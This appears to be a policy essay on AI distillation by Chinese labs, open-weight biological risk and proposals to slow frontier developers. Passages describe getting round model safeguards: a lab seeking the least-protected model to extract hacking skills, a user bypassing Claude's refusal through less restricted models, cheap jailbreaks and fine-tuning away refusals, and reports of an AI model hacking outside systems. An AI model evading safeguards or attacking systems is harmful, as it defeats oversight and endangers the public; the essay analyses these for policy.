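The US government has made similar accusations. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, though according to Nextgov he also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "systematic extraction" from American models, as CyberScoop reported. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

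China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

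The ministry is right that the practice is common. Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, and the American coding company Cursor built a model directly on Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch. But both companies used a model whose weights Moonshot had published, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about false identities, stolen payment cards and a service it does not offer in China.

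Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts. The company competes with those it accuses, and the accusations make it easier to defend the tighter chip controls it supports. But the copying itself is hardly in doubt. OpenAI gave Congress a similar account of DeepSeek's methods, according to Just Security, and Google has documented such campaigns without naming the companies behind them.

### How much copying shortens the lag

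A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's independent estimate falls between these positions. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold computing gap severalfold but does not close it. If "severalfold" means three to five times, and training costs fall at the older rate, copying would save a follower 10 to 15 months. That would cut the predicted lag from 22 months to between 7 and 11, which is close to the actual lag. This agreement is not strong evidence, because Epoch calls its estimate a weak guess and the rate is out of date. If costs fall twice as fast, copying saves only five to eight months.

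Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build American open models, is more sceptical. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought that many tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's small share would make almost no difference. Overall, he did not consider copying crucial, and doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

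Lambert was writing about the February figures. At his rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the February total. This weakens the part of his argument that depends on quantity, but not his point that a developer must still do its own reinforcement learning.

If copying were decisive, such an enormous increase in it should have brought Chinese models much closer to the American ones. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi accepts that distillation helped Moonshot but says an early estimate put K3's general ability exactly on the existing Chinese trend. The extra copying may have achieved little, or Chinese developers may have needed it just to stay seven months behind, since American companies were also increasing their computing power quickly.

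The evidence on hacking is mixed too. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, and Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests. That would explain why it could still be strong in other subjects. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because of the same filters. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those had weaker protection. So part of GLM-5.3's improvement at hacking probably came from American models.

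Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, although Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are not available to the public and Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil either as of September. Moonshot may have developed the skill through its own further training. It could also have copied general reasoning ability from other models and built on that. Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

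A proper test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The nearest substitute is to see what happens when copying gets harder. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. The claim comes from a single unnamed source, but it is more direct evidence than a count of exchanges.

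### Methods, staff and stolen weights

Followers can also copy ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's computation, although the figure for o1 is a guess. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. In such cases, just learning that something is possible helps a follower a lot, because it can stop spending money on approaches that may never work.

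Leading companies now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that new methods had come to spread mainly through people changing jobs. This does not favour followers much, since researchers also move to the leaders, which usually pay more. Leaders can also read the work of followers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish a good deal. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas comes close to making up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

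Stealing a leading model's weights would have a far greater effect, because it would reduce the lag to almost nothing and require no training. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case, but in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing other AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Someone who stole the weights would have the leader's current model but would still need the means to build the next one.

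### Chips

US export controls have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips. They have got around this partly by smuggling chips and partly by renting them abroad. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. Distillation is another way around the shortage, and Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

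A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences intended to restrict Chinese companies' rental of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually goes six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027.

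Doubling the time between releases less than doubles the lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches a leading model that is five months old. With releases every six months, Moonshot is 11 months behind just before each new one. With yearly releases, it is 17 months behind at that point, so defenders would sometimes have six more months to prepare. They would gain less if another open developer released a good model in between.

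Z.ai has tried to manage with less. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets the model match others three or four times larger. If that is true, the shortage has led Z.ai to do useful research of its own.

Needing American chips is different from needing OpenAI or Anthropic. If both companies stopped work, Moonshot could get chips at least as easily as it does now, and might pay less for them.

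### What happens to followers if the leaders slow down

Suppose the leaders stop improving their models for 18 months, and a follower starts seven months behind. If it can only copy, it catches up after about seven months and then has nothing left to copy. If it progresses independently at its present speed, it finishes 11 months ahead of the leaders. If it loses half its speed once there is nobody to copy, it finishes five and a half months ahead.

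In all three cases the gap closes during the first seven months. The leaders would therefore lose most of their lead in a short pause, even if followers did nothing but copy, as long as the leaders kept selling access to their existing models. The argument that slowing the leaders slows everyone applies only once the followers have caught up. Keeping a new model off the market slows followers sooner, because they cannot distil a model they cannot use. But the leader could still lose control of that model internally, as OpenAI did in July.

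Copying also affects who is to blame. A company that develops a dangerous ability and sells it through a weakly protected service has contributed to what its copiers later publish. Z.ai's search for the least protected American model shows that the leaders' precautions matter. The follower still decides whether to add safeguards and whether to publish the weights.

The evidence suggests that the followers depend only partly on copying the leaders. Several Chinese developers almost certainly copy on a large scale and would probably be further behind if they could not, but there is little evidence that they would stop improving. They do their own reinforcement learning, American companies have built on their work, and Moonshot matched Mythos 5 at network attacks without any known access to it. If only the leaders slowed down for a long time, the followers would probably slow down too, but the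 followers would still overtake them eventually. How long this would take is much less certain, because it depends on how fast Moonshot or Z.ai could improve with nobody ahead of them, and neither has been in that position.

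## Whether one released model is enough for a biological attack

A lag of a few months is most useful to defenders who can act quickly. Software companies often can, but biology is a much harder case for the view that followers add little risk. A contagious germ could spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed. Regulators first authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, yet hardly anyone outside the trials had received a dose by then.

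Governments could prepare by stockpiling masks, cleaning indoor air, watching for outbreaks and requiring companies to check orders for synthetic DNA. These measures take years to put in place, so a six-month lag would give defenders only a small part of the time they need. AI can speed up the planning much more than the building. Defenders also don't know which germ to expect, whereas a software company that hears of a flaw knows what to fix.

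But this argument assumes that an attacker mainly lacks good advice. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which nobody can download. A released model would be enough only if its advice made up for most of the missing skill.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received any training in the techniques.

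Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a result just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

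So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, such as AI making the typical task five times as easy for a beginner.

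The models often recommended the wrong materials for the hardest design task, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. The laboratory also supplied everything the participants needed and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and put all the steps together.

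Newer models are more capable than the ones in this trial. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on biology tasks that also require software skills. It also describes an older OpenAI model writing a working procedure and running it on a laboratory robot, which could partly make up for the hands-on skill that novices lack. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. CAISI judged the open model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model Hong's participants used.

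Good results on a computer do not show that a beginner would now succeed in a laboratory, since the 2025 models also did well on written tests. But the trial offers only weak reassurance about the December 2026 models. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

### A deliberately misused version of gpt-oss

In its 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a much more capable attacker who knows how to train AI, can collect specialised data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. The company then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser. The resulting model was very good at answering written questions, but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

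On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The misused version generally scored slightly higher than any other open model. OpenAI had not given the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba the same extra training, so the misused version's real advantage was probably even smaller.

The comparison with closed models is more debatable, because OpenAI used a version of o3 that never refused, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version. An attacker who could not jailbreak o3 would have gained more from gpt-oss than this comparison suggests.

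Both comparisons are now out of date as evidence about open models in general, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 are far more capable than gpt-oss. A more recent study, by the American open-model developer Reflection, is less informative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan, on paper, the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help, but the trial doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It had few participants, one of them an extreme outlier, and it was meant to find out which model helped more. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

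### Danger thresholds and how companies judge them

Leading companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model may have crossed one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is close to CB-1.

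In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treated the model as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, but not CB-2. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. None considered it equal to a world-leading specialist. It rarely produced new ideas, overstated how well its plans would work and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

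A defensive exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

It is also getting harder to judge whether a model has reached CB-2. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that November's Mythos 5.2 is still below CB-2, but doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch a sudden improvement in advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the AI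 researcher David Krueger's point that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Companies that publish their models' weights most need evidence of safety, because they can't correct a mistake after release.

Open models have probably passed the lower threshold already. OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology by August 2025. If open models are four to eight months behind in biology, as they are in general, some of them reached that level between about December 2025 and April 2026. No known catastrophe has followed. This fits with Hong's trial, which tested models of about the same age as ChatGPT Agent. It also suggests that the companies set the lower threshold cautiously. It is much less reassuring about CB-2, because Anthropic judges that none of its models has crossed that threshold yet.

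### Why an open model crosses a threshold sooner

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai wrote the framework together. It gives two main reasons. Developers usually test a model in the form they release, but an attacker can train an open model further, so the test should measure what a skilled and well-funded group could get the model to do. An open release also reaches many more kinds of people. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the result, people without that skill can download it.

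If a closed model's safeguards stop 95 per cent of would-be attackers, and an open model gives half as much help but stops nobody, the open model adds ten times as much risk. If the closed model's safeguards stop only half of the attackers, the two models add the same risk. An open model should therefore have a much lower threshold than a well-protected closed model, but not one much lower than that of a closed model like Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI could jailbreak for a few dollars.

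Refusals built into an open model reduce the risk somewhat, because some people will not bother to remove them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's refusals in place, so a determined user could get at least as much from the model as the testers did.

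A closed developer can keep adjusting its safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, because the model had been blocking too much harmless work. If that proves to be a mistake, the company can restore the blocks. It can also give different users different access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two products are the same model, but that only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The developer of an open model has to choose one level of protection for everybody.

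Closed models also let a company notice suspicious work. In May, Anthropic's filters flagged a user linked to a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that it is unclear whether anyone meant to use the research for a weapon. But *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) recounts that when Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through a private network connection.

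### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can filter dangerous biology out of the text they train an open model on. Users can undo most other safeguards, but they cannot reactivate knowledge the model never had. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted malicious training far better than models given safeguards after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents.

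OpenAI trained gpt-oss on roughly half the text from several biology collections, but it still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the text is a mild measure, however, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better when it removes an entire field of science than when it targets a narrow topic.

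Removing a whole field from the training data makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering also cannot stop a user from giving the model the missing material, for instance by connecting it to a search engine. The model would then have to interpret papers in a field it was not trained on, which is probably harder than recalling what it knows, but may become easier as models get better at reasoning. A follower that filters its own data could also bring back some dangerous ability by training its model on an unfiltered model's answers. Filtering protects people only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open model does it.

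### Whether a small attack would come first

Scott Alexander accepts that open models may help terrorists, but thinks governments can wait to restrict them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he argues that people hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has happened. He adds that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. When someone kills two people instead of one, he thinks, the government will panic and ban open models, long before anyone can kill millions.

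He also gives what he considers the strongest objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. Going from one to the other takes about nine doublings. If the effect doubles every month, that is nine months, and if it doubles every four months, it is three years. The table shows the chance that no small attack comes first, assuming that attacks happen at random and at a steady rate:

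| Small attacks recognised as AI-assisted, per year | 9 months between stages | 18 months | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| One | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| Three | 11% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the world towards the bottom of the table. But only attacks that investigators connect to AI count as warnings, and someone who runs an open model privately leaves no record with a company. Alexander also expects AI-assisted hacking to frighten governments into acting, whatever happens in biology. Such hacking has not yet stopped open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, although that attack came from closed models and Moonshot is outside American jurisdiction.

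A more serious problem is that a ban cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Say an attacker spends eight months preparing with an open model that doubles an attack's effect. If that multiplier doubles every two months, the newest open model on the day of the attack will multiply the effect by 32. A ban the next morning would prevent the thousandfold model but leave the 32-fold one in circulation. If the multiplier doubles every month, the newest model will already multiply the effect by 512, and the attack will have come almost too late to serve as a warning.

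Alexander's argument is therefore sound if progress in biology is slow and attempts are fairly common. It is much weaker if progress is fast. His fallback, a ban, works far better for closed models, because a government can order a company to switch them off. People can keep using the last open model released before the ban, train it further and add tools to it, so even a modest yearly chance of a catastrophe continues until defences are ready.

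### What the leader and the first release each add

Current evidence does not show that one released model is enough for a novice to carry out a catastrophic biological attack, but it does show that a single release ends the developer's control over who gets the model's help. In biology, that loss of control could matter for years.

The leading developer creates the capability and decides when it first exists, but few people can misuse the model while it stays behind good safeguards. If 1,000 people would attempt an attack with its help and the safeguards stop 95 per cent of them, 50 still get that help. The other 950 can get it once someone releases an equally capable model without working safeguards, so most of the exposure comes from that first release. A second unguarded model of the same ability adds very little, even if its developer is just as careless.

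The first unguarded model could also be a closed one that anyone can easily jailbreak, or a leader's model if someone steals the weights. But followers are still a large part of the biological risk, even if they never invent anything dangerous. This is not true of every catastrophe. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse.

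## The Pacing the Frontier proposals, which bind the leading developers

Rules for the leading developers make the most sense as a protection against loss of control, which can happen inside a company that has released nothing. The best-developed proposals of this kind are in an open letter that employees of frontier companies published in July 2026 and two essays that Amodei published later that year.

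### The letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, and sets no speed limit or date. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that it asks for preparations for a slowdown rather than an immediate one.

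The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had 1,386. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, two developers that are not among the leaders. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the idea works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

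### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei went further and called for AI companies to slow down. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he was worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks in some countries already work with embedded supervisors in this way.
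2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

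The November essay outlines a possible American law with five principles. Lifland quotes much of the detail:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or by organisations they license |
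| Embedded evaluators | Make the first step of the September plan compulsory |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

The federal government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally, or selling it. That would cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

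Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

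### Why aim at so few companies

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and everyone knows who they are. A government could place evaluators in all of them, which it could never do with everyone who downloads an open-weight model. If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, it would also start at these companies.

Leading developers also depend on people who can punish them. Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Leading companies also need investors and large customers, while someone who strips the safeguards from an open model can do it anonymously.

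But shame works only on conduct that other people can see. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders could not condemn the executives at the time because they did not know about the warnings. The embedded evaluators may therefore matter more than any of the other proposals.

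### Whom the existing rules cover

Several American rules already focus on large or leading developers. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

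Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions similar requirements in New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mostly codified existing industry practice, while stricter ones failed.

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, but a threshold based on computation tends to miss followers, because training keeps getting more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as it once did for image recognition, a follower could match a leader's 1.5 × 10²⁶-operation model about five months later using less than the law's threshold of 10²⁶. The law would then not cover the follower, though its model would be equally dangerous.

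A lower threshold would help. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, says a bill Anthropic drafted would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and complains that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the same rate of improvement, a follower would need almost three years to match the leader's model without crossing this lower threshold. Sacks wants the bill limited to true frontier companies, but the breadth he objects to would let it reach fast followers. It would also burden many start-ups whose models are harmless.

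The White House's review of new models is narrower. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to design a classified test of hacking ability to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

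In August the administration settled the details but did not publish them. The review applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. It would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or xAI. American open-weight models are exempt, whatever they can do. By September the large companies had seen the rules but most open-source developers had not, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

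The review is voluntary, but executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky. They had reason to think so. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier that summer, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei called it only "a start".

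| Rule | Whom it covers | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that have used over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Followers that match a leader's model with less computation |
| White House review | Developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability | All open-weight and all foreign models |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Everyone else, including every Chinese developer |

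"State of the art" is also a moving standard. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading developers have advanced, so a new closed model at the level of Mythos Preview might no longer qualify for review, even though the world would be no better able to withstand it than before.

### How much delay the proposals would buy

In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. Forecasters who have modelled the measures he proposed in November estimate that they would delay that point by much less.

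The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the delay stops only the pretraining of one model. Staff can still do research with existing models and improve them with further training.

The waiting period does more because it applies to every new frontier model. Researchers have to keep using the previous model while they wait, so the next one arrives a little later, and these delays add up over several generations. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research does not slow down much because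 the previous model is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost laughably small. Even if superintelligence were six generations away, and research stopped completely during each wait, 14 days per generation would add only 12 weeks. He compares the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei is offering to slow to 85, while Häggström wants the car to stop.

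These estimates come from a single model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company could weaken the rule by calling an improved model an update, so somebody would have to decide which models count as new.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Regulators could measure that directly. Amodei's fifth principle instead requires them to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its capabilities, and the science of risk assessment is not yet good enough to settle disputes about that. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less.

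### Whether the leaders can afford it

The main objection is that a careful company which slows down simply lets a less careful one overtake it. Amodei gives figures that make it possible to test this. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies slowed down and the Chinese ones continued at full speed, the American lead would change roughly as follows:

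| Measure | Delay | If the lead was 6 months | If the lead was 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Almost 5 months ahead | Almost 11 months ahead |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | About 2 months ahead | About 8 months ahead |
| The lower end of Amodei's hope | 1 year | 6 months behind | Level |
| The upper end | 2 years | 18 months behind | 12 months behind |

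The objection is therefore weak against what Amodei has proposed, since the American companies could adopt even the 60-day wait and stay ahead. It is much stronger against a delay of a year or two, which he says would greatly reduce the risk, because that is longer than their lead. They could delay that long and stay ahead only if Chinese developers also slowed down, either because they had less to copy, could not get chips, or had a government that agreed to it. Amodei supports tighter chip controls partly for this reason, so his proposal for the leading developers also depends on rules for those who follow them.

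A company acting alone can delay less before it loses its lead. If it is three months ahead of its American rivals, the 14-day wait would leave it almost two months ahead, but the 60-day wait would put it about a month behind. This may be why Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait voluntarily but wants a law to require the longer one. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be better off slowing down but no company can safely do it alone.

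Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay in such a close race, while the AI Futures Project thinks the delay will hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive. Both could be right, because Anthropic can lose customers if it launches a product later, even if its research continues at nearly the same speed.

A company with a lead can also use some of it to make its next model safer. The estimate of two to three days measures how much later the danger arrives, not how well prepared Anthropic will be. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could help far more than the two or three days of delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. This probably also slows its capabilities research.

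So far, the public has to take Anthropic's word for how much it gives up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on other kinds of training anyway, which embedded evaluators could find out.

### Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic is still racing

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed law but not with the strategy behind it. He argues that Anthropic, to lead a race to the top on safety, also races to superintelligence, and that this makes its rivals do both as well. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, but says that a leader influences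 the others more.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with rough numbers. If things go well 80 per cent of the time when Anthropic builds superintelligence first, but only 60 per cent when a rival does, then stopping alone looks like a mistake. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, for instance, competing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 per cent to about 67 per cent.

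That calculation assumes that the rivals would be just as reckless without Anthropic. If having one fewer competitor made them hurry less and raised their chance of a good outcome from 60 to 70 per cent, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race. Mowshowitz essentially objects that competition lowers everyone's chances. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and anyone who runs a leading company has an obvious reason to underestimate it.

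### Safety policies that loosen when a rival is careless

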